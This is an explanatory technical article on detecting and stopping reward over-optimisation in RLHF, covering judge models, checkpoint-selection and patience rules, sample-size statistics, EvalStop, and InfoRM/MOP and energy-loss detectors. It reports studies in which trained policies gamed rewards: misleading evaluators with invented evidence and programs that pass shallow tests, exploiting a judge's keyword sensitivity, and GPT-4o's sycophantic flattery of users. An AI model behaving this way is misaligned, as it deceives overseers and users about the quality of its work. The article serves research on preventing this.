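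Scoring every training answer with a large judge is expensive, so small judges trained on its labels are an attractive alternative. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trained a classifier on the internal activations of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to predict whether GPT-4o would say that an answer met a given criterion. Used as the reward, the classifier produced a better policy than an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts and took 10.7 times as long to judge.

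A manual check of GPT-4o's labels found 90.9 per cent agreement on individual criteria, weighted by importance, and 96.0 per cent on which of two answers was better. Both figures are far higher than the 75 per cent for GPT-5-nano, but the test answers included some written to earn full marks and others written to score badly, which are easier to compare. Most disagreements concerned softer qualities such as completeness and clarity. A policy trained on the small judge could exploit GPT-4o's errors about those qualities, which would make GPT-4o a poor choice to validate it.

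Validation takes far fewer verdicts than training, so a developer can use a better judge for it. Liu and colleagues' policies generated at least 1,024 answers per step, or more than 1.2 million in a full run. Checking 1,000 prompts at 12 checkpoints would take 12,000 verdicts, about 1 per cent as many. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), for example, trains policies with judges of 3 or 20 billion parameters and grades them with gpt-oss-120b, which it uses only for evaluation. However, the 20-billion-parameter judge belongs to the same model family as the grader, so the two may share errors.

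A judge may also be unable to do the task it is marking. One proposed defence is for it to commit to its own answer before reading the candidate's. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested this on a task the judge could not solve, and the results got worse in both runs. In one run, the optimiser converged on the judge's answers, and the final answers were exactly as correct as the judge's own. Before relying on a judge, a developer can test it on validation prompts with known solutions and use a different scorer for the kinds of question it gets wrong.

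Correcting the judge against human labels can cause overfitting too. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes a self-improving software agent whose optimiser found, without being directed to, that the judge was sensitive to certain keywords. The developers had tuned a judge on ten cases, and it came to fit those ten better than it fit human judgment in general. The agent was not an RLHF policy, but a judge prompt adjusted to agree with a handful of human ratings needs testing on fresh ones for the same reason.

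### When human approval rises and correctness does not

Reading the answers exposed the deception in Liu and colleagues' experiment, but people can also be fooled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after PPO. They chose tasks with known solutions so they could compare human approval with correctness.

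In the reading task, a 7-billion-parameter model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own test cases. The team hired 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience, paid them more for correct decisions, and did not tell them which model had produced each answer.

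For reading, the team used two reward models, one fitted to human ratings of similar arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the benchmark and 0 otherwise. This imitated the evaluators in a pilot study, who had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after PPO | Wrong answers approved, before and after PPO |
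|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific ratings | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena preferences | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases, and the trained policy was harder to check. A developer who chose the checkpoint with the highest human approval would still have kept the trained policy each time. With the task-specific reward, evaluators did worse than chance.

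Errors were harder to spot after training. In the reading task, the trained policies' wrong answers came with more convincing made-up evidence and more consistent arguments. Their incorrect programs were harder to read but often passed all of the evaluator's tests. One such program passed 26.8 per cent of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program passed 58.3 per cent but failed the evaluator's first test.

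Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so lack of effort does not explain the result. Error rates rose for 71 to 90 per cent of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, so a few gullible people did not cause the increase. When the team trained policies on actual correctness, accuracy improved and wrong answers misled people far less often, which suggests that the cause was the flawed rewards rather than reinforcement learning itself.

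The experiment used small models from 2023 and strict time limits. Wen and colleagues did not test whether more time or greater expertise would have helped the evaluators. A developer who spot-checks a few answers may still be in much the same position as those evaluators. With validation prompts that have known solutions, the developer can compare approval with correctness at every checkpoint. On 250 questions, the standard error of an accuracy near 50 per cent is about 3 points, so a 14-point rise in approval without a matching rise in correctness would stand out.

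### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Many qualities that matter to users cannot be checked against a correct answer. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's pre-release checks.

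| Check | Result before launch | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed test sets, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good | None of the deployment tests tracked sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it | The measurements were not detailed enough to reveal sycophancy |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some thought the behaviour felt slightly off | Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about tone and style |

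OpenAI's measurements of the update were favourable, but its testers felt vaguely uneasy about it. OpenAI launched it because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The GPT‑4o update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

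The A/B test had the same weakness as the new reward. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. If users tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the change then looks like an improvement in the A/B test. Only the expert testers, who applied a different standard, noticed a problem.

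OpenAI went back to the previous release. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its deployment process and treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release. Neither of its posts about this includes evaluation scores or how long the model had trained, so outsiders can't tell whether an earlier checkpoint of the same run would have been acceptable.

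## 2023 to 2026: rules for choosing the checkpoint

After scoring several checkpoints on validation prompts, a developer has to decide which one to keep. The checkpoint with the highest score may not be the best, because the scorer may share the reward model's errors or the score may be high by chance. Rules published since 2023 deal with these two problems in different ways.

### Keeping the highest reward

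Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, trained policies with PPO to find out which reward models produce the best results. To deal with over-optimisation, they scored the policy on validation prompts every 200 steps and kept the checkpoint with the highest reward.

The rule can catch over-optimisation only if the validation reward comes from a different model than the training reward. If the same model scores both, the rule guards mainly against overfitting. In the over-optimised run of the first worked example, it would have selected step 1,000, the checkpoint with the lowest win rate.

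The scores also have to be on a fixed scale. During training, Huo and colleagues standardised each reward by the mean and variance of the previous 1,000. This helps keep PPO stable, but you can't compare checkpoints by their standardised rewards. If the average raw reward climbs from 1 to 3, the average standardised reward stays near zero, because the mean being subtracted climbs too.

Huo's team checked the policy every 200 steps. Each step used only 64 answers, so they checked it every 12,800 answers. AlpacaFarm's PPO run did best after roughly 20,000 to 41,000 answers. Checking at Huo's interval would have given a developer at least one checkpoint inside that range.

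### Reading answers at several KL distances

In *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023) at Google and the University of Illinois used human reading as well as validation reward to choose checkpoints. They trained one model to answer requests and another to improve the first one's answers. For each model, they grouped the saved checkpoints by KL divergence from the starting model and took the one or two with the highest validation reward from each group. They then read these checkpoints' answers to 10 to 20 examples and picked the best checkpoint.

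Grouping matters because reward usually rises with KL divergence, so the checkpoints with the highest rewards tend to be those that have moved furthest. If a developer groups the over-optimised run from the first worked example at 5, 10 and 20 nats, the reader sees steps 400, 600, 800 and 1,000, and can choose step 600, where the win rate peaked. A shortlist of the two highest rewards would have contained only steps 800 and 1,000.

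The reader was needed because the answering model's reward model agreed with the annotators on only 84 of 128 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness data. But a sample of 20 answers reliably reveals only common faults. A fault that occurs in 20 per cent of answers has an 89 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 10 answers and a 99 per cent chance in 20. For a fault that occurs in 5 per cent of answers, the chances are 40 and 64 per cent. Twenty answers are also too few to rank two checkpoints of similar quality, because a win rate measured on them has a margin of error of about 22 percentage points. The reader must be able to recognise the faults too, which Wen and colleagues' evaluators often failed to do.

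### Stopping when a capability falls

In *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (2024), Kutalev and Markoff tested their policy during PPO on public benchmarks, including GSM8K (school mathematics), HumanEval (programming) and MMLU (general knowledge). They stopped training if any score began to fall.

They attribute the damage PPO does to a model late in a run to rescaling the advantage, which measures how much better an answer scored than expected. To keep training stable, they rescaled the advantages in every batch to the same spread. Early in a run, the differences between answers are large and informative. Once the reward levels off, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but rescaling makes them as large as before. The policy therefore keeps changing by about the same amount at each step, but in directions set mostly by noise.

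The rule worked as intended, and the final model's benchmark scores were unchanged or only slightly lower. But in side-by-side comparisons with the starting model, it had improved on some types of task and got worse on others. Kutalev and Markoff suspect that their reward model was less reliable on the types that got worse. For instance, when their assessors preferred the shorter of two summaries, the reward model scored that summary higher only 34 per cent of the time. A mathematics test doesn't measure how well a policy writes summaries, so a developer needs to combine this rule with a measure of answer quality.

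Tracking many benchmarks also produces false alarms. Suppose a developer tracks five, and each has a 5 per cent chance of appearing to fall at any check when nothing has changed. At least one will then appear to fall in 23 per cent of checks, and the chance of a false alarm within ten checks is 92 per cent. The paper doesn't specify how large a fall must be to count. A developer could set a minimum for each benchmark based on its measurement error, or repeat the test before stopping.

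### A patience rule

A patience rule allows a few validation checks without improvement before it ends the run. It has three settings and returns the best checkpoint found, which is usually not the last one.

```
interval     = 25 steps    # time between checks
min_gain     = 1 point     # smallest rise that counts
max_failures = 3           # checks without such a rise

best = starting policy; best_score = 50; failures = 0

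after every interval:
    score = win rate of current policy on validation prompts
    if score >= best_score + min_gain:
        best = current policy; best_score = score; failures = 0
    else:
        failures = failures + 1
    if failures == max_failures: stop training

return best
```

The over-optimised run had win rates of 55, 61, 63, 58 and 49 per cent at 200-step intervals. With a minimum gain of 1 point and a limit of two failures, the rule stops training at step 1,000 and returns the checkpoint from step 600. If the developer raises the minimum gain to 3 points, the rise from 61 to 63 no longer counts, so the rule stops training at step 800 and returns the checkpoint from step 400. The stricter setting saves 200 steps of training, but the checkpoint's win rate is 2 points lower.

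Allowing more failures wastes some training after the peak, but with a check every 25 steps, three failures waste only 75 steps. Stopping too soon can be worse. With 180 prompts, about one check in 19 will give a score at least 6 points too high. If the policy's true score is rising by 1 point per check, it will need about six more checks to catch up, and a rule that allows three failures will probably end the run first. The developer can reduce this risk by using more prompts or by averaging each score with the previous one.

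When a run levels off, the rule usually stops it reasonably soon. If the checkpoints are all equally good, the minimum gain is zero, and the errors are independent, then each check is equally likely to give the highest score. After ten checks, the chance that none of the next three beats the best score so far is 10/13, or 77 per cent.

The same loop can include a capability test, so that a checkpoint becomes the new best only if its benchmark scores have not dropped.

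### How many prompts a comparison needs

The settings of a patience rule mean little if the scores are too noisy. For a win rate near 50 per cent on n prompts, the 95 per cent margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.25/n)

| Validation prompts | Margin of error | Average excess of the best of 31 equal checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 180 (the Koala set) | ±7.3 points | 7.7 points |
| 253 (as in Yuan and colleagues' early stopping) | ±6.2 points | 6.5 points |
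| 805 (AlpacaEval) | ±3.5 points | 3.6 points |
| 1,570 | ±2.5 points | 2.6 points |

These margins apply to one checkpoint. The margin for the difference between two checkpoints measured on separate sets of prompts is √2 times as wide. A developer needs about 1,570 prompts per checkpoint, nearly nine times the size of the Koala set, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 5-point drop at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

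Giving both checkpoints the same prompts reduces the number. Prompts on which both win or both lose then say nothing about the difference, so only the prompts where the result changes add noise. If the result changes on a share s of prompts and the win rate drops by d, the number needed is about

7.85 × (s − d²)/d²

This design needs about 620 prompts to detect a 5-point drop if the result changes on 20 per cent of them, and about 310 if it changes on 10 per cent. It helps most when comparing neighbouring checkpoints, which often give similar answers. The developer has to keep the verdict on each prompt, because the two overall win rates don't show how often the result changed.

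Sampling several answers to each prompt helps too, but less than the number of answers suggests. With s answers to each of n prompts, the variance of the average score is

(variance between prompts + variance between answers to one prompt / s) / n

Suppose the variance between prompts equals the variance between answers to the same prompt. A developer who samples 32 answers to each of 128 prompts has 4,096 answers, but the average score is only as precise as one from single answers to about 250 prompts. Extra answers to the same prompts don't reduce the error from having drawn easy or hard prompts. When two checkpoints are compared on the same prompts, much of that error cancels out, and the extra answers become more useful.

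### The best checkpoint looks too good

The last column of the table shows the effect of choosing the checkpoint with the highest measured win rate. A run of 750 steps with a check every 25 steps has 31 checkpoints, counting the starting policy. If all 31 are equally good and their errors are independent, the highest win rate on 180 prompts will be about 7.7 points too high on average. If shared prompts give the errors a correlation of 0.5, the excess falls to about 5.4 points.

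The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates. With 180 prompts, it is 5.7 points for ten checkpoints and 9.3 for a hundred. A developer who also chooses among learning rates and KL penalties has to count every combination of settings and checkpoint as a candidate, so nine settings with 31 checkpoints each make 279 candidates.

Separate test prompts remove the excess but make the estimate less precise. Splitting 2,000 held-out prompts into equal validation and test sets raises the margin of error from 2.2 to 3.1 points.

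The developer can shortlist every checkpoint whose score is too close to the best to tell apart, then choose among them by another measure, such as a length-controlled score or the smallest KL divergence. A small KL divergence is a sensible tie-breaker because, under Gao and colleagues' formula, stopping too early does less harm than stopping too late by the same factor.

Li, Qian and Mou (2026), in *What should post-training optimize?*, studied policies meant for best-of-n sampling. They compared their method, TEA, with GRPO, a widely used algorithm that rewards each answer relative to the average for its prompt. Each run lasted 450 steps, with separate prompts for training, validation and the final test. They applied the same selection rule to every method, using 128 validation prompts with 32 answers each, and the chosen checkpoints all fell on multiples of 25 steps.

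They also compared the methods at step 450, regardless of which checkpoint the rule had chosen. Each score below is the reward of the best of 128 answers, averaged over 500 test prompts.

| | Checkpoint chosen on validation prompts | Step 450 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 12.33 (step 100) | 12.62 |
| TEA | 13.68 (step 425) | 13.60 |
| TEA's lead | 1.34 | 0.99 |

For GRPO, the rule chose a checkpoint that scored lower on the test prompts than the last one, at step 450. Resampling the answers probably doesn't explain the gap of 0.28, because the two scores differ by only 0.01 for a variant of TEA whose chosen checkpoint was also the last one. The 128 validation prompts may have been unrepresentative. The validation score also can't have measured the best of 128 answers directly, since the team sampled only 32 per prompt.

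Li and colleagues conclude that TEA's advantage does not come from checkpoint selection. TEA still beats GRPO when the last checkpoints are compared, but its lead shrinks by about a quarter, mostly because GRPO's last checkpoint scored higher than its chosen one. Reporting a fixed checkpoint beside the chosen one lets readers see how much the selection changed the result. The average of the last few checkpoints would also work, as long as the developer decides in advance which ones to include.

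The reward model used to train GRPO also scored its answers, so the higher score at step 450 doesn't show that the answers had improved. An outside judge, DeepSeek-v4 Pro, compared the methods but not the two GRPO checkpoints. It preferred TEA's answers to those of the chosen GRPO checkpoint on 152 of 250 prompts, or 60.8 per cent, which is well outside the margin of error of 6.2 points. Against another version of GRPO, TEA won 54.4 per cent, which is within the margin.

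### Why choosing with a judge is safer than training on it

A judge that a policy would learn to exploit in training can still be useful for choosing a checkpoint. Suppose the judge overrates a certain stock phrase. A policy trained on the judge's verdicts will learn to use the phrase everywhere. If the policy instead trains on a reward that the phrase doesn't affect, the phrase's frequency will vary between checkpoints only by accident, perhaps from 1 to 2 per cent of answers. At worst, the judge's bias will then favour the checkpoint at 2 per cent.

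KL divergence gives this difference a number. Suppose a developer has k checkpoints and would otherwise pick one at random. Under the random pick, any set of answers has at least 1/k of the probability that it has under any one checkpoint. The ratio of the two probabilities is therefore never more than k, so

KL(chosen checkpoint ‖ random pick) ≤ log k

For 31 checkpoints, the limit is 3.4 nats in total across the answers to all prompts, because the developer makes a single choice for the whole policy. Training can adjust the answer to each prompt separately, so a policy that has moved 10 nats per answer has moved 8,050 nats over 805 prompts.

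The limit bounds how far choosing a checkpoint can shift the policy, but even a small shift can do harm. If one of the 31 checkpoints is badly flawed, a judge that favours the flaw would choose it every time, compared with 3 per cent of the time for a random pick. This is most likely when the judge shares an error with the training reward, as the gold judge did in Liu and colleagues' experiment, because training then produces checkpoints full of answers that exploit the error.

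Reusing the same judge also weakens the protection. If a developer does 50 training runs and chooses once among all 1,550 checkpoints, the limit rises only to 7.3 nats. It rises much faster if each choice shapes the next run. If the developer picks the best of 31 checkpoints, continues training from it, and does this 20 times, the limit reaches 69 nats. Adjusting the reward model or the training data after each result has a similar effect, because the judge's preferences then influence which policies are available. If the developer uses the judge's verdicts as training labels, the limit no longer applies.

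Using new validation prompts helps rule out checkpoints that scored well on the old prompts by chance, but it doesn't correct the judge's errors. After many rounds of tuning, the developer needs a judge or a group of people whose verdicts did not influence any earlier choices.

### EvalStop: a stopping rule for shared computers

Companies that rent out computing power for fine-tuning run many customers' jobs at once, and an over-optimised run occupies processors that another customer could use. In *EvalStop*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) proposed that the software assigning processors to jobs should also end runs that are getting worse. EvalStop uses only the evaluation scores, unlike detectors that read the model's internals. When an RLHF job's score falls at two checks in a row, EvalStop ends the job, keeps its best checkpoint and frees the processors.

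EvalStop was tested in a simulator, with 200 jobs in each of five repetitions. In the main test, 80 per cent of the jobs were RLHF runs and the rest were other kinds of fine-tuning. The simulator made 60 per cent of the RLHF runs over-optimise, so their evaluation scores peaked between 55 and 75 per cent of the way through and then fell. In the other 40 per cent, the score rose, with some noise, until the end. EvalStop's input did not identify which runs were which.

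| Stopping rule | Over-optimised runs stopped | Stops that were correct | False-positive rate | Planned computing saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop every RLHF job halfway | 100% | 57.1% | 64.5% | 46.5% |
| Stop when the training loss levels off | 38.3% | 57.0% | 24.7% | 3.2% |
| EvalStop | 99.3% | 98.3% | 1.5% | 9.9% |

Stopping every job halfway saves the most computing but also ends all the healthy RLHF runs. Zhang and colleagues describe the false-positive rate as the share of healthy RLHF runs stopped, but by that definition the rate for this rule would be 100 per cent. The published figures fit a rate calculated over all jobs that were not over-optimised, including non-RLHF jobs. If all the jobs EvalStop wrongly stopped were RLHF runs, it still stopped only about 2.3 per cent of the healthy RLHF runs.

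EvalStop's saving is modest because two declines take time to appear. With a check after every 15 per cent of a run, a score that peaks at 65 per cent usually can't fall twice before the check at 90 per cent. Checking every 5 per cent raised the saving to 24 per cent of planned computing, and checking every 30 per cent reduced it to less than 1 per cent. These simulated savings don't subtract the computing used for evaluations, so the best interval depends on how much computing each check takes.

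The number of declines required before stopping mattered just as much. When one decline was enough, EvalStop stopped 127 jobs, although only about 92 were over-optimised. (A caption gives 160, which would be nearly every RLHF run.) When it waited for four declines, it stopped at most two jobs, because too few checks remained after the peak.

The low error rate depends partly on how the simulator models a healthy run. Real runs often level off, and noise alone can then produce two declines in a row. If a run's quality stays constant and the measurement errors are independent, six checks will include two successive declines about 52 per cent of the time. Stopping such a run does little harm if it has finished improving, but some runs improve again after a flat stretch.

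A slow, uneven decline causes the opposite error. Suppose the win rate goes from 63 per cent to 62, 62.5, 61, 61.5 and 60. The score never falls twice in a row, so EvalStop lets the run continue. The patience rule above would stop it at 61 per cent, after three checks without a new best.

Zhang and colleagues found that at least 91 per cent of stops remained correct when they raised the standard deviation of the evaluation noise to 0.05. If the score is a win rate between 0 and 1, that is the standard error on about 100 prompts. The simulated score is always right on average, so these tests cover random errors but not a judge that the policy has learned to fool. With such a judge, the score would keep rising and EvalStop would have no decline to detect. A test on real training records would need human ratings of the checkpoints, to provide a measure of whether a stop was correct that is separate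 from the evaluation score.

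## 2024 to 2026: warning signs inside the run

EvalStop relies on an evaluation score. Some other signals come from the text of the answers or from numbers inside a model, so they need no judge or new preference labels. The simplest of these signals are by-products of training, but since 2024 researchers have also proposed detectors based on a model's internal representations.

### Four cheap signals

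A sudden rise in KL divergence suggests that the policy is moving quickly towards something the reward model scores highly. But KL depends on how unusual the new behaviour was for the reference policy, not on how harmful it is. If a share p of the reference policy's answers have a certain feature, and the new policy gives only those answers, the KL divergence is −ln p. Suppose the reference policy refuses a fifth of all requests. A policy that refuses every request has moved only 1.6 nats, while one that opens every answer with a harmless greeting, which the reference policy used once in 1,000 answers, has moved 6.9 nats.

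The right amount of movement also varies with the kind of request. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, trained Llama 3 8B with and without a KL penalty and had GPT-4 compare each policy with a third. Counting ties as half, the unpenalised policy won about 40 per cent of its comparisons on helpfulness prompts, and the penalised policy won 24 per cent. On harmful requests, the unpenalised policy won 19 per cent and the penalised policy 51 per cent. The penalty apparently made the policy worse at helping and better at handling harmful requests, so a single KL limit would not have suited both.

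Growing answer length suggests that the reward model favours long answers. In the same project, policies trained from Llama 2 7B on a standard reward model wrote much longer answers than those trained on the team's own reward model. But length is a misleading warning sign when the extra text is useful. Asked for alternatives to the Chrome browser, the policy trained on the standard reward model briefly described three browsers, while the other policy described four in more detail. The longer answer was the best according to the paper's comments, so a length alarm would have flagged the better policy on this prompt.

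Output entropy measures how widely the policy spreads its probability over possible answers or next words. A fall suggests that the policy is settling on a few stock responses, but it could also mean that the policy has learned the right answer. If a policy moves from an even split between two answers to 99 per cent on one of them, entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.06 nats whether or not that answer is correct.

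Developers can measure repetition by the share of short word sequences that are distinct, or by the overlap between different answers. More repetition suggests that the policy has found phrases the reward model scores highly. In Miao, Ding and colleagues' paper, one over-optimised answer, about odd Christmas traditions, keeps wishing the user a wonderful holiday season, which a count of repeated phrases would probably catch. Another, about soil for cactuses, goes on to give instructions for moving a succulent outdoors. Most of those sentences are new, so a phrase count could easily miss the digression.

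Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *When Updating Stops Being Learning* that policy entropy, two measures of repetition and the variance of the reward all fluctuated during training without signalling a decline in accuracy. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on its own output for 15 rounds and tested it on mathematics problems. Accuracy peaked at 43.0 per cent in round 4 and fell to 28.9 per cent by round 15.

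The model's methods nevertheless became less varied. The team sampled eight solutions to each of 500 problems at several checkpoints. Between the accuracy peak and the last round, the entropy over distinct solution paths fell by 36 per cent, and the number of different correct paths per problem fell by 47 per cent. A policy can thus keep varying its wording while using fewer ways to solve a problem.

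### InfoRM: a reward model with a bottleneck

InfoRM is the reward model that Miao, Ding and colleagues developed. They presented it in 2024, and their 2025 paper adds a detector for over-optimisation and an early-stopping test. A standard reward model can use anything about an answer that happens to predict the annotators' choices, including its length. InfoRM limits how much information about the answer can reach the score:

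1. A language model reads the prompt and the answer. An added layer, the encoder, then returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of 128 or 256 numbers.
2. The model draws each number from a normal distribution with that mean and standard deviation. The resulting list is the answer's latent representation, a point in what researchers call the latent space.
3. A small network, the decoder, turns the list into a reward.

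The training loss adds a charge to the usual preference loss:

loss = preference loss + β × KL(encoder's distribution ‖ standard normal distribution)

The second term covers both answers in a pair. This β sets the strength of the bottleneck and has nothing to do with the KL penalty on the policy. For each number in the list, the KL divergence is

½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A number that always has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 is pure noise and adds no penalty. To carry information, its mean has to change with the answer, and its noise usually has to shrink. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.82 nats, which adds 0.08 to the loss at the team's preferred β of 0.1. Training therefore tends to keep information only if it reduces the preference-prediction loss by more than the penalty it adds.

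The reward models' test results fit this account. On Anthropic's test pairs, which resembled the training data, InfoRM was about as accurate as a standard reward model in most cases. On RewardBench, a public test with different data, it was 1.2 to 3.8 points more accurate, depending on the underlying language model.

### Why over-optimised answers become outliers

Miao, Ding and colleagues plotted answers from before and after reinforcement learning in InfoRM's latent space. The starting models' answers formed a cluster, and most of the trained policies' answers lay in or near it. The answers GPT-4 had labelled as over-optimised lay well outside it. The pattern held for four language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters on 15 data sets. In a standard reward model's latent space, the points were more scattered and outliers did not reliably match GPT-4's labels.

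The team's explanation is that the bottleneck removes most differences unrelated to preference. Good answers on different subjects can then have similar representations, while an answer that departs from what people want stands out. The penalty on information also pulls the representations of ordinary answers towards a common centre.

A bad answer will not necessarily be an outlier. The bottleneck discards information that did not help predict the annotators' choices. If annotators rarely noticed invented statistics, InfoRM is unlikely to keep the information that separates them from real ones, and an answer full of invented statistics may land in the middle of the cluster. A developer can build the detector from existing preference data without paying for new labels, but the detector will tend to miss the same flaws the annotators missed.

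### Calculating MOP

To turn the pattern into a single number for each checkpoint, the team defined the Mahalanobis outlier probability (MOP), the share of answers that lie unusually far from the starting model's cluster:

1. InfoRM encodes the starting model's answers to a set of prompts. The developer calculates their average m and their covariance matrix Σ, which records how much each number varies and how the numbers vary together.
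2. At each checkpoint, InfoRM encodes the policy's answers to the same prompts. For each representation s, the developer calculates the squared Mahalanobis distance, D² = (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m).
3. If the starting model's representations follow a normal distribution in d dimensions, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with d degrees of freedom. This gives the probability p that an ordinary answer would lie at least as far out.
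4. MOP is the share of the policy's answers with p below 0.01.

Mahalanobis distance measures each deviation against the usual variation in that direction. Suppose ordinary answers have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another. If an answer lies 2 units from the centre, its squared Mahalanobis distance is 1 along the first direction, which is unremarkable, but 16 along the second. When the team tried straight-line distance instead, over-optimised and ordinary answers overlapped heavily.

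With 128 dimensions, ordinary answers have an average D² of 128, and the cut-off is about 168. The developer needs many reference answers to use that cut-off, because errors in the estimated covariance matrix make new answers look too distant. If the data were exactly normal, about 22 per cent of new answers from the unchanged starting model would count as outliers with 805 reference answers, and 1.4 per cent with 10,000.

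The team's own procedure has two more steps, which change these figures. It first transforms the representations in a way that preserves local differences, then drops extreme starting-model answers so that the rest look more normal. Dropping them also makes the cluster look narrower than it is, which can cause more false alarms. A developer should therefore calculate MOP on a second set of answers from the starting model and use the result as the baseline.

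### Stopping a run with MOP

In the team's runs, MOP stayed low early in training and then rose sharply as outliers appeared. The team tested early stopping with Llama 2 7B and a standard reward model. GPT-4 compared the trained policy's answers with the starting model's on prompts from AlpacaFarm (including the Koala set) and Anthropic's helpfulness data.

On both data sets, stopping with MOP gave a substantially higher win rate than training on the standard reward model without early stopping. It also beat training with a KL penalty, which was a reasonably strong comparison because the team had tuned the penalty's strength by hand from eight values.

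These results are good evidence that the unpenalised run went on too long, but weaker evidence that MOP identified the right stopping point, because stopping at some fixed early step might have worked as well. Comparing MOP's checkpoint with the one GPT-4 ranked highest would show how much worse MOP's was, if at all.

The paper's account of the test does not give the MOP value at which training stopped. The 0.01 cut-off applies to a single answer. A developer could base a stopping limit on the starting model's outlier rate. If 2 per cent of that model's new answers are outliers, the standard error on 805 prompts is about 0.5 percentage points, so a limit of 3.5 per cent would be three standard errors above the baseline. Requiring two checks in a row above the limit would further reduce false alarms.

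MOP is most useful when it is independent of the training objective. The team also trained some policies with a penalty on the Mahalanobis distance, which discourages outliers. A low MOP in those runs is partly a result of the penalty, so it is weaker evidence of answer quality.

The calculation flags individual answers, so the developer can read the outliers first when MOP rises. Reading 20 flagged answers may reveal a new fault sooner than reading 20 chosen at random, but a developer who reads only flagged answers will miss a fault that lies inside the cluster.

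### Energy loss in the final layer

A second detector uses the policy itself and needs no special reward model. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF*, measured what happens to the numbers that pass through the policy's final layer. They define a layer's energy loss as

energy loss = ‖input‖₁ − ‖output‖₁

Here ‖·‖₁ means the sum of the absolute values. If the input is (3, −2, 1) and the output is (2, −1, 1), the sums are 6 and 4, and the energy loss is 2. "Energy" is only a name for these sums. The loss for a whole answer is the average over its tokens.

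During PPO, the final layer's energy loss gradually rose in Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek 7B. The trained policies' answers generally had higher energy loss than those of the starting models, and the increase was larger for over-optimised answers than for normal ones. Similar patterns appeared with Llama 2 7B, and on both dialogue and summarisation.

GPT-4 labelled which answers were over-optimised, as it did in the InfoRM work. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and people also compared the quality of policies' answers, but the reported link between energy loss and individual faults depends on GPT-4's labels.

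The paper offers a theoretical reason for the link. Under certain conditions, a higher energy loss lowers the maximum mutual information between the prompt and the answer. Mutual information measures how much the answer depends on the prompt, so a policy that gives nearly the same reply to everything has little of it. However, a lower maximum does not mean the actual value has fallen. If a policy's mutual information was only half the maximum, the maximum could drop by a third without affecting the policy's answers.

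Energy loss rose throughout PPO training, including the early part, when answers usually improve, so a rise alone is not a warning sign. The paper associates over-optimisation with an "excessive" increase, which leaves the developer to decide how much is excessive. Energy loss values differ in size between language models, so it is risky to reuse one model's limit for another. A developer could compare each answer's energy loss with the spread among the starting model's answers, then check the most extreme answers by hand.

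### A stopping signal for self-training

Wang, Li and colleagues proposed a signal for a different kind of training, in which a model writes its own questions and learns from its own answers. They suggest that the model stops improving when a new round of data contains little that wasn't in the previous round.

After each round, they fit a separate language model of 160 million parameters to that round's questions and answers. They then use it to score the next round's text. The score is the average negative log-probability per token, which is high when the text is hard to predict. The signal is the difference between two averages:

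information gain = score of the new round − score of the previous round

The small model has learned only from the previous round, so a positive gain suggests new content. If the model fits the previous round's text exactly, the gain equals the KL divergence between the two rounds' text plus the change in entropy. The rule stops training when the gain stays below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds. For example, if the first gain is 0.40 nats per token, the limit is 0.04.

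The team tested the rule on six runs of 15 rounds, using five published self-training methods and a basic loop of their own. Validation stopping was a patience rule that allowed two rounds without a gain in accuracy on held-out problems. The last column of the table shows the checkpoint that turned out to have the highest test accuracy. All figures are accuracy on MATH, a set of math problems whose answers a program can check.

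| Method | Last round | Information gain | Validation stopping | Best in hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic loop | 28.93% | 42.99% | 42.99% | 42.99% |
| STaR | 36.37% | 44.87% | 45.18% | 45.43% |
| SPIN | 37.41% | 46.61% | 47.55% | 47.55% |
| AZR | 41.58% | 47.22% | 48.11% | 48.27% |
| R-Zero | 44.32% | 47.86% | 48.62% | 48.74% |
| R-Diverse | 45.47% | 48.36% | 49.58% | 49.91% |
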